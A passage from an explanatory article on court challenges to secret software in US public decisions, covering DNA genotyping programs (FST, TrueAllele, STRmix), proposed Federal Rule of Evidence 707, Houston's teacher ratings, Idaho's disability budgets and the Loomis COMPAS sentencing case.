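The study is more convincing on borderline results. In 294 of the comparisons, at least one version of FST gave a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000, and the verbal description changed in 39 percent of these. The function had altered all forty mixtures in the study, so the share across ordinary casework would be lower. Still, this range includes the ratio of 156 for one of the guns in Johnson's case and a ratio of 133 in a Brooklyn assault trial where no other physical evidence linked the defendant to the attack.

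The researchers called the number of affected samples modest and found no sign that anyone had meant to disadvantage defendants. They objected mainly that a defendant could not have known that the program had dropped data in his case. Like New Jersey's buffer overflow, the fault seldom mattered but could still decide a person's case.

Under the protective order, Adams was able to show that the function could discard helpful evidence, but he could not warn the other defendants whose cases had relied on FST. After the unsealing, any of them could have an expert check whether the function had affected their result. Academic researchers could also test the program on hundreds of samples, at no cost to a defendant. Clarkson University has since published data and software tools for comparing FST with rival programs.

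The study needed the validation data as well as the code. The laboratory had handed over this data on paper in 2012, after litigation in the Brooklyn case, and defence staff had to scan it and retype part of it. The laboratory has never released the original version of FST, so the researchers approximated it by disabling the function.

### The laboratory's defence

The medical examiner's office called Adams's criticisms stylistic and maintained that FST's calculations were reliable. In September 2016, it had told its clients that it would replace FST with STRmix, a commercial program that dozens of public laboratories used. It cited changing FBI standards and denied that FST was deficient. Timothy Kupferschmid, the office's chief of laboratories, compared the switch to trading in a pickup truck that still worked well. The announcement came a few months after Caproni's order, but there is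 no direct evidence that the code review prompted it.

Prosecutors have also disputed the importance of reading the code. In February 2021 a New Jersey prosecutor, Elson, argued in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration* that testing had exposed the function and reading the code had only confirmed it. The brief quotes an article in which STRmix developer John Buckleton and colleagues called the function "minor and largely innocuous" and said that programmers normally find errors this way.

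Matthews and colleagues agree that testing played a part, crediting an examination of the code "in conjunction with independent testing". But the laboratory had refused to give outsiders even the working program, so outsiders could not have run those tests without a court order. Elson's argument therefore supports giving defence experts both the code and a copy of the program they can run. Testing can reveal odd behaviour, and experts can then read the code to find the rule behind it, in this case the 97 percent threshold.

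### State v. Rochat

The most serious consequence for a conviction came in New Jersey. In 2017 a jury convicted Daniel Rochat of murdering Barbara Vernieri, who worked at his father's real estate agency, and he received a life sentence. Investigators had swabbed a kitchen sink in a condominium Rochat used and sent the samples to the New York laboratory.

FST calculated that one DNA mixture was 71.2 million times more probable if Vernieri and an unknown person had contributed to it than if two unknown people had. This mattered because it placed the victim's DNA in a sink that Rochat could use. FST also calculated that the mixture was 575 times more probable if the contributors were Vernieri and an unknown person than if they were Vernieri and Rochat, a result that favoured Rochat.

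The trial judge had refused to hold a Frye hearing. After the conviction, an appeals court ordered one, and the trial court again found the evidence acceptable. In January 2022, the appeals court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, in an opinion by Geiger (2022), *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*. It held that the State had not shown general acceptance of either FST or the laboratory's "low copy number" technique, which the laboratory had used on both sink samples to copy tiny amounts of DNA through extra cycles.

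The hidden function was only a secondary reason for the court's decision in Geiger. The main reason was that nobody outside the laboratory had used or examined FST, and that approval by the DNA Subcommittee could not substitute for general acceptance among scientists. Matthews and colleagues had in fact published their tests three years before the decision, but the court relied on a 2018 hearing that predated their publication. The court also relied on *People v. Williams*, a 2020 ruling by New York's highest court that a trial judge should have held a Frye hearing before admitting FST results. The higher court saw "an invitation to bias" in a program whose only developer was also its only user.

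The opinion described the function by quoting *State v. Pickett*, an earlier decision in which the same appeals court wrote that the code review proved FST unreliable and that the program "had to be eliminated". That overstates what happened, because the laboratory gave other reasons for retiring FST, and the 2019 study found that the function seldom turned an exclusion into an inclusion. Federal judges have been more receptive to the program. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers New York found no error in a trial judge's decision to admit FST results, despite testimony from Adams.

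### The earlier convictions

In September 2017 the Legal Aid Society and the Federal Defenders of New York asked the state's inspector general to investigate thousands of past cases that had relied on FST or on the low copy number technique. The DNA Subcommittee, which had approved both methods, reviewed the complaint and found no merit in it. It said the laboratory's checks on the revised versions of FST had been adequate. In February 2018 the inspector general declined to open an investigation, in a letter that gave no reasons.

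Defendants have therefore had to challenge FST one case at a time. In 2021 the laboratory still used the program for new comparisons with evidence it had first tested before 2017, and prosecutors continued to offer the results in court. In *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a Brooklyn prosecution for a 1980 murder, the Frye hearing lasted from February to November 2022, and Adams and Matthews both testified for the defence. Challenges are harder for people who pleaded guilty after seeing an FST result, because courts are reluctant to reopen guilty pleas.

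## TrueAllele and STRmix: the terms of inspection and a tool that passed it

In 2019, a New Jersey murder defendant asked for the code of TrueAllele, a program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Cybergenetics still had a product to protect, whereas FST's owner was already retiring that program when a court made its code public. The company offered a limited inspection, and the two sides argued for months over the conditions.

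On the night of 16 April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One person died, and a bullet wounded a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks, then found a revolver and a ski mask along the route they said Pickett had taken. Conventional DNA analysis identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the swabs from the guns were too poor for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked Pickett to the revolver as well as the mask, and did not link Ferrara to any sample.

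Like FST, TrueAllele and its rival STRmix are probabilistic genotyping programs, which interpret mixed DNA samples statistically. Lemieux (2025) describes STRmix's method in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. The laboratory first produces a graph whose peaks show which alleles it detected and how strongly. STRmix proposes DNA profiles for the possible contributors, tests how well they would explain the peaks, and moves on to another combination. It starts from a random guess and takes 100,000 accepted steps to reach a plausible region before the main search begins, so nobody could check the calculation by hand. Pickett's lawyers added that successive TrueAllele runs on the same sample could return very different likelihood ratios.

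### The ruling in State v. Pickett

No New Jersey court had yet considered TrueAllele, so prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing. Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, the outside software TrueAllele relied on and the company's engineering records. The trial judge refused in June 2020, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021.

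The appeals court held that if the State relies on an expert who uses novel probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant may inspect the source code under a protective order, provided he shows a "particularized need" for it. He may also see the records of how the company designed, tested and changed the program, including its bug reports. A judge deciding whether the defendant has shown that need should consider four factors:

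1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports the request
2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order
4. any other relevant factors unique to the case.

The first factor matters most in practice. In *State v. Ghigliotty*, a year earlier, the same court had set aside an order for the algorithms behind a ballistics imaging device because nothing concrete in the record supported it. In Pickett's case, Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who had examined FST, explained in a 24-page declaration what he needed and why. A defendant therefore needs an expert who can explain what an inspection might show, but does not have to identify a fault in code he has never seen.

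Under the fourth factor, the court distinguished DNA software from breath-test machines. A laboratory can compare a breath reading with the alcohol in the driver's blood, but there is no true value to compare a likelihood ratio with. The court concluded that the closest substitute was to check that the code did what the science required. This slightly overstated the problem, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program wrongly includes someone else. It is much harder to tell whether a ratio of 10,000 in a particular case should have been 1,000, and a jury hears only the ratio for its own case.

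### Two sets of terms

Cybergenetics first offered inspection under a non-disclosure agreement. The defence proposed a court order instead.

| | Cybergenetics's first offer | The defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | A defence expert with no commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | Experts with no commercial or employment interest in competing software, and others who accept the order's terms |
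| Setting | A time and place of the company's choosing, under the eye of a company representative and a video camera | A stand-alone computer that the company provides |
| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Ordinary notes, with excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Running the code | Viewing only | The expert may use "necessary software" |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

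Both sides were willing to exclude competitors, so they did not disagree over the usual fear about trade secrets. The company's ban on anyone with a research interest could also have excluded the academics who know the field best.

By February 2020 the State had accepted a court order, agreed to let experts keep their notes, dropped the inspection fees and offered to host the inspection at the prosecutor's office. It still insisted on supervision, handwritten notes and a ban on copying or photographing anything. It also kept the $1,000,000 penalty, even for negligent handling. The defence would have had to submit to the Pennsylvania courts and buy $3,000,000 of liability insurance. The trial court postponed oral argument at least seven times while the lawyers tried and failed to agree.

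Adams said these terms would defeat the purpose of a review. If he could not compile or run the code, he could not test how it behaved. Without the internet, storage devices or any way to copy passages, he could not properly document what he found. A ban on email would keep him from consulting biologists and statisticians about the parts outside his field. He also doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for a breach.

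Cybergenetics let outsiders run TrueAllele through a cloud service without buying it, but this gave them only black-box access. An expert who can run the source code can also pause it partway through a calculation and see which instruction produced an odd result.

Perlin supplied the figure that most undermined the vendor's terms. He estimated that one person reading TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. The arithmetic is right for someone working 2,000 hours a year, but the estimate assumes that a single reader gives every line the same attention and never runs the program. Ten people would finish in about ten months at that speed, and reviewers normally search for the parts that matter. The appeals court did not need to decide whether Perlin was right, because if reading the code took that long, an expert with a pen in the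 prosecutor's office could not review it adequately.

The judges left the final wording to the trial court, but they had found no other source code order with terms this rigid. They pointed to a model protective order that the federal court in northern California uses in patent cases, which lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic financial penalty. Cybergenetics wanted stricter terms for a murder defendant than the model order sets for patent litigants, who are often inspecting a business rival's code.

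### The case for relying on validation studies

Prosecutors argued that scientists can tell whether a program works without reading its code, by running it on DNA mixtures with known contributors or on past casework and examining the results. Cybergenetics and crime laboratories had done thirty-six such studies of TrueAllele since 2009. Guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, a body of forensic scientists, call for testing but do not require code review. The state attorney general added that Pickett was in effect demanding an infallible program, which the Frye standard does not require.

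Other courts had mostly agreed with the vendor. Eighteen had refused to order an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code, and Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* counts more than twenty-five cases elsewhere about whether to admit the software's results. The first appeals ruling was *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania case unrelated to New Jersey's breath-test case of the same name. The court reasoned that scientists could validate a computerised process without public access to the code, and cited two peer-reviewed studies. In 2015 a California appeals court relied on *Foley* when it denied a defendant access to the code in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*.

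The New Jersey judges called this line of cases a "house of cards". Perlin had taken part in both studies cited in *Foley*, but the Pennsylvania court had not mentioned this. By 2021 there were thirty-six studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the thirty-six examined whether the source code correctly implemented the method, a separate check that a panel of presidential science advisers had recommended in 2016. Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than any the studies had tested. That matters because software can change after it is tested, as FST did when its developers added the hidden function after the main validation study.

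The court had weaker support for using STRmix as a warning. It wrote that after a court forced STRmix's owners to reveal the code in 2015, analysts discovered errors that had led to misleading results. The developers objected within two weeks. According to STRmix (2021), outsiders had inspected the code three times under confidentiality terms, and none had found an error that affected its performance. It said users and staff had found all fourteen errors discovered since release. They found three because a result looked odd, and eleven by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's.

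The best-known error came to light in Queensland, Australia. Several groups supporting Pickett, citing a newspaper report, told the court that the error had affected sixty criminal cases. The company behind STRmix replied that the laboratory had reissued statements in twenty-four cases, with minor changes at most, before those cases came to court. The company had an interest in saying so, but the appeals judges acknowledged that testing had revealed STRmix's errors before anyone found them in the code.

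The company also conceded that some errors had been in the program during the three inspections and that the reviewers had missed them. This supports the vendors' view that testing catches more errors than reading the code does. It also means that laboratories were using validated software on real cases while it contained undiscovered errors. The correction removes one of the court's examples but does not affect its main reason, because the prosecutor had conceded that nobody independent had ever examined TrueAllele's code.

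### After the disclosure orders

On 16 February 2021, the day STRmix's developers published their reply, prosecutors asked the appeals court to reconsider. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutors argued the judges had relied on incorrect information. They later made the same argument to the state's Supreme Court. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court in Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code.

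It is unclear whether defence experts in either case ran the code, or what they reported if they did. TrueAllele is therefore a precedent for the right to inspect and for reasonable terms, but it offers no evidence about how often inspections find problems.

### State v. Caneiro: what the reviewers saw

The defence did inspect STRmix in the New Jersey case against Paul Caneiro, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a couple and their two children in Colts Neck in November 2018. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, used version 2.5.11 of STRmix to analyse thirteen items of evidence, and the State Police laboratory later used version 2.8.0 on two samples. Caneiro asked the court to exclude the results from both versions.

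STRmix is a joint project of two government-linked forensic institutes in New Zealand and South Australia. The parties agreed to a protective order for the older version in August 2022, and a judge signed another for the newer version in April 2024. The first review took three days, from 1 to 3 November 2022, although Caneiro's lawyers had expected it to take one. A second review followed in May 2024.

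Adams carried out the first review. He thought the order entitled him to a working copy that he could run while he read the code, but he could not get the program to build. He asked for more documents on the first morning and received them after lunch, then found that he also needed a licence file. Because he never got the program running, he could not confirm that the code he read was the version Bode had used. He said he had asked the owners' lawyers for help, which they apparently denied. STRmix's developer John Buckleton learned of the problem only from Adams's report, dated nine months after the visit.

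Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed both versions. He too ran into technical trouble, which the owners solved when he contacted them. He did a static review, reading the code without running it. He looked across the whole program and studied only certain parts in detail. He would have liked to run it, but the defence had not hired him to do that.

Martin thought both versions were professional and well written. His most specific concern was that the older version lacked SafeMath, which the newer one included. This function checks whether a number is too large for the space the computer has set aside for it. Martin did not report that its absence had produced a wrong result, and neither he nor Adams identified an error that had affected Caneiro's results.

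### Independent verification and validation

The defence then argued that STRmix was a safety-critical system, meaning software that can cause catastrophic harm if it fails, and that engineers have an established procedure for such systems. Verification checks that the software meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. For the most critical systems, people independent of the developers should do both. The defence experts relied on IEEE 1012, an engineering society's standard that ranks software on four levels by the harm a failure could cause. Adams put STRmix at the highest level.

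On this view, a defence expert's visit could not make up for what the developers had left out, because an expert reading the finished code cannot create records of tests that nobody ran or requirements that nobody wrote down in time. Martin found no sign that the developers had tested the older version's components separately or together. Mats Heimdahl, a software engineer at the University of Minnesota, objected that they had written the requirements document after the program, so the document described what STRmix already did. He also said that they should have consulted the courts and someone representing suspects before designing the program. The defence concluded that no New Jersey court could ever find STRmix reliable without independent verification and validation.

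Caneiro was asking for much more than Pickett had. Pickett wanted the code so that his expert could test the State's claims, whereas Caneiro already had the code and argued that the evidence should be excluded whatever his experts found in it. The law had also changed in February 2023, when New Jersey's Supreme Court replaced the Frye standard in criminal cases with one close to Daubert, making general acceptance only one consideration among several.

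The trial judge, Marc Lemieux, heard twelve days of testimony and argument and admitted the evidence in March 2025, in a ruling of more than 200 pages. He found STRmix reliable in principle, as both laboratories had set it up, and as they had used it in this case. The prosecution had offered evidence of validation and wide use. In its brief, the State of New Jersey (2025) called STRmix the predominant program of its kind in the United States, where a US Army laboratory first used it on a real case in 2014.

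Lemieux gave little weight to most of the software criticism. He wrote that Heimdahl had seen that the developers had not followed his preferred practices, assumed there must be errors, and looked no further. Cross-examination also showed that Heimdahl's earlier statements about errors in STRmix, including some in his brief supporting Pickett, rested on inaccurate newspaper reports. Adams could point to departures from engineering norms but not to any specific unreliability in the code. He acknowledged that STRmix came closer to IEEE 1012 than any other genotyping program, though he allowed no "partial credit". The judge trusted Martin more, partly because Martin distinguished his own preferences from minimum standards and accepted that IEEE 1012 was voluntary.

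Lemieux had good reason to reject an automatic rule. A developer who writes the paperwork late can still produce a program that calculates correctly, and the defence's test would have excluded STRmix even if every result were right. His criticism of Adams also seems fair, since Martin asked for help and got it. But the lack of reported errors is only modest evidence that there are none. Neither reviewer had run the code, although one of Caneiro's lawyers demonstrated the finished program in court. The judge acknowledged that the State had to prove reliability, and he described its experts as STRmix's developers, early proponents and regular users. Independent verification would have provided evidence from people with less stake in the result.

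Secrecy was no longer the main obstacle for the defence. Martin reviewed only what his contract covered. Keith Inman, a forensic scientist, received the State Police laboratory's underlying validation data and wanted six more months to finish analysing it. He thought neither laboratory had tested enough mixtures of DNA from relatives, who share many alleles. Another defence expert, Karl Reich, questioned whether either laboratory could rely on STRmix for people who had left very little DNA. Reading the source code could not settle those objections, because they concerned the samples each laboratory had used to test the program. Lemieux left some of these questions for cross-examination at trial.

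### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In both New Jersey cases a human expert presented the software's results, which gave the defence someone to question and a reliability standard to invoke. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 likewise requires experts to show that the tools they rely on are reliable, but it may not apply when a non-expert witness simply reports a machine's output. For example, according to the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract reprinted in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

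The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the public comments, which the committee took from August 2025 to February 2026, as mixed. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" covered too much. Some wanted the committee to wait until a problem arose, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said one already had, especially in criminal cases.

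The committee revised the draft in May 2026. Its members include Valerie Caproni, the judge who ordered disclosure of FST's code. The new version covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

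The draft's explanatory note covers several of the issues from *Pickett* and *Caneiro*. Judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it, for example through research licences. They would also consider whether the system has been validated in conditions similar to the case, and whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, although validation studies might overcome that problem. The note does not include a right to source code, and a vendor could satisfy much of it by licensing a working copy to outside researchers.

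Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee did not recommend adopting the revised draft, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026, where the committee would ask whether it needed the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

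## US public bodies' scores for teachers, disability budgets and sentencing

Many scores are never tested for reliability under a standard like Federal Rule of Evidence 702. A school district can act on a score without going to court, and Wisconsin judges do not have to apply the rules of evidence at sentencing. People who lose a job, a benefit or their liberty partly because of a score can still invoke their constitutional right to due process. Teachers in Houston, disabled adults in Idaho and a convicted man in Wisconsin all did so, with very different results.

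### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly on how much their students' test scores had improved. It used EVAAS, a "value-added" model licensed from the software company SAS. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas could describe the method only in outline.

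EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was, to get an index. A teacher at 2 or more was "well above" average, one between −1 and 1 showed no detectable difference, and one below −2 was "well below". If a teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth and the standard error is 1.4, the index is −2.14, in the lowest of the five bands. With a standard error of 1.6, the index is −1.88, one band higher.

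Student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, but 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued. SAS treated its source code and equations as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the underlying code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that it could not correct a known mistake in one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's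 scores. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the federal government had dismissed over drug tests. In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), an appeals court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. A general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Smith thought the teachers were, if anything, worse off, since chemists agree on how to detect cocaine but there is no accepted way to measure good teaching.

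The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He said that if a public agency makes such serious decisions with an algorithm that the people affected cannot check, the court should "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The usual objection about leaks to competitors does not apply to this remedy because the vendor keeps its code secret, though it may lose a customer.

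Smith's ruling of May 2017 allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial and dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. The procedural claim concerned whether SAS had calculated each score correctly by its own method, from the right data. Smith treated this as separate from whether the method measured good teaching, an issue on which the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Due process therefore gave the teachers a strong argument about whether the scores were calculated correctly, which the DNA cases call verification, but a very weak one about whether the method measured good teaching, which they call validation.

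The two sides settled in October 2017. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), in the trade magazine American School & University, reported that the district would stop using the system. The AFT, the Houston teachers' national union, described a narrower promise to restrict the use of value-added scores, along with $237,000 for legal costs and a joint panel on teacher appraisal. A statement about the settlement, reproduced in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), said the district could no longer dismiss teachers over these scores because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

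The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, but it had told the court that it might return to EVAAS. The settlement protected teachers against that. It did not make the code available for inspection, so teachers who had already left could not use it to find out whether their scores had been right.

### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's secret formula belonged to the state itself. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care that lets some adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly budget for each of them. In 2011 it cut many of these budgets, by as much as 42 percent according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*. The organisation's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, says the department called its reasons "trade secrets"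 and refused to disclose the formula.

The lawsuit began in January 2012. An early injunction, also titled *K.W. v. Armstrong*, restored the plaintiffs' earlier services. The department could not reduce their budgets again until it had sent them adequate notices and let them copy the documents behind the calculations. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the extension of this protection to all of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The department later agreed to let participants and the general public inspect and copy its budget formulas, models and tools, which is much wider access than disclosure to one expert under a protective order.

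In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho examined the disability budget formula. An assessor visited each participant and filled in a six-page inventory of needs. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

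Anyone could follow this arithmetic once the department released it. The serious faults were in the data used to calculate the dollar amounts. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Others were incomplete or implausible, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total.

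The department replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown errors and poor quality control. A large enough sample limits random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when records go missing in a pattern, as the department's own research analyst, Derrick Snow, found they had. The area around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there.

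The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little. They knew they should recalculate the tool every year but had not, and they had never counted how many people had inadequate budgets. When the department still let staff reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of the ones they reviewed. That probably overstates the tool's general error rate, because people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for a review, but so high a rate would be unlikely if the tool worked well. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but this average gave the court no information about the hundreds who needed more.

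Much of this evidence came from questioning Snow and other officials under oath. A reader of the formula would have learned that age reduced a budget by $3,190.68, but not how few usable records that figure was based on.

Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily. To decide what further protection they needed, he used the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the person's stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. He gave the department ninety days to produce four plans:

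- to improve the tool, with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and test it regularly
- to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that participants had to meet to win a larger budget on appeal
- to find a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut
- to let participants use the relevant parts of the assessment booklet at their hearings.

The only privately owned item was the booklet for the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised, a copyrighted questionnaire that assessors used, published by Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. A few points on the questionnaire could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it, and hearing officers would not make the department produce it. The publisher feared lost sales and said people would learn to give the answers that scored best. Winmill decided the risk of error outweighed these concerns.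 A protective order could cover the booklet, and most participants would need only the scoring pages and worksheets.

### Idaho's long search for a replacement

The parties settled, and Winmill approved the terms in January 2017. They hoped to have a new tool in about two years. The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, or SIS-A, which belongs to the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared it with two alternatives. Apparently nobody had asked whether participants could read the user's manual.

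The lawyers asked in 2021, and the association refused. In 2023 another judge on the case, Candy Dale, ruled that the state must give participants the manual when they request it for a budget appeal, or find another vendor (Lutz, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023). According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the court said the plan to hide the manual "defies logic" (updates collected under ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). The court confirmed its ruling in March 2024. The association then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

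Conditions on federal funding also contributed to the delay. In 2020 Winmill had set a deadline of June 2022. Shortly before that deadline, federal officials attached conditions to extra pandemic funding that, according to the department, required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. The department chose to wait until the conditions expired and did not ask the court for more time. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). Winmill called part of the decision "a close call" and ordered the state to pay for a year of monitoring by the plaintiffs' lawyers. He did not blame the department for choosing the SIS-A, because nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual.

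By then a special master, Ruby Moore, was helping to choose another tool. *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, a state budget paper from January 2026, described the department as "back to square one" and suggested withdrawing money that the legislature had approved in 2022 for services tied to the abandoned model. Together with a cut already in force, this would leave payments to care providers 10 percent below their September 2025 level.

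In the meantime, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The case has therefore protected them from cuts for more than a decade, but it has not produced a working replacement. The department could have avoided part of that delay by making access to the manual a condition of choosing the SIS-A. It would then have learned of the refusal before building a new budget system around the tool.

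### Why Wisconsin allowed a secret score in State v. Loomis

Wisconsin's corrections department uses COMPAS, the program that scored Glenn Rodríguez in New York. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

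Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and in July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. He argued mainly that defendants have a right to accurate information at sentencing, and that he could not check his score because Northpointe kept the formula secret. Earlier courts had held that defendants must be able to see the report a judge reads before sentencing them.

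The court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. He had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. This reply addresses only false inputs, and even then, as in Rodríguez's case, a person who finds a wrong answer cannot show how much it raised the score.

The court had better support for its finding that the score had made little difference. The trial judge had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not be challenging that sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge had given the risk assessment as one of his reasons when he ruled out probation, and a judge's later account of his own reasoning is difficult to test.

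Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex, though he and the State disagreed about how it did so. He believed the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said it only compared men with other men. The court approved the practice without resolving this disagreement, because it accepted that taking sex into account made predictions more accurate.

The judges did restrict how courts may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The sentencing judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

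- the program's owner has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
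- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings call for caution but give judges no guidance on how much to discount a particular score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, though an appeals court would find that distinction hard to enforce. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that her colleagues had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, the only party that knew how the tool worked.

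Smith mentioned *Loomis* in the Houston case and described the COMPAS score as a "non-determinative factor". Houston had likewise claimed that its teacher ratings were one factor among several, but Smith did not believe it, because the district had an official goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers with poor scores. The outcome in both cases depended heavily on how much the decision rested on the score. That gives agencies a reason to call their scores advisory, so a challenger needs evidence of what officials do with them, such as the district targets and staffing figures that the Houston teachers had, whereas Loomis had one sentencing transcript.

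### Testing COMPAS without the code

The Wisconsin judges knew of one large study by outsiders, which ProPublica had published two months earlier. ProPublica, the news organisation that later obtained the code of New York's DNA program, noted the court's use of the study in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). Its reporters did not have Northpointe's formula. They used data on 10,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare COMPAS scores with what the defendants later did. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's summary of the results, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low risk.

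Northpointe disputed the analysis. Arguments of this kind are hard to resolve because a score can be equally trustworthy for two groups by one measure and very unequal by another. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 600 | 300 |
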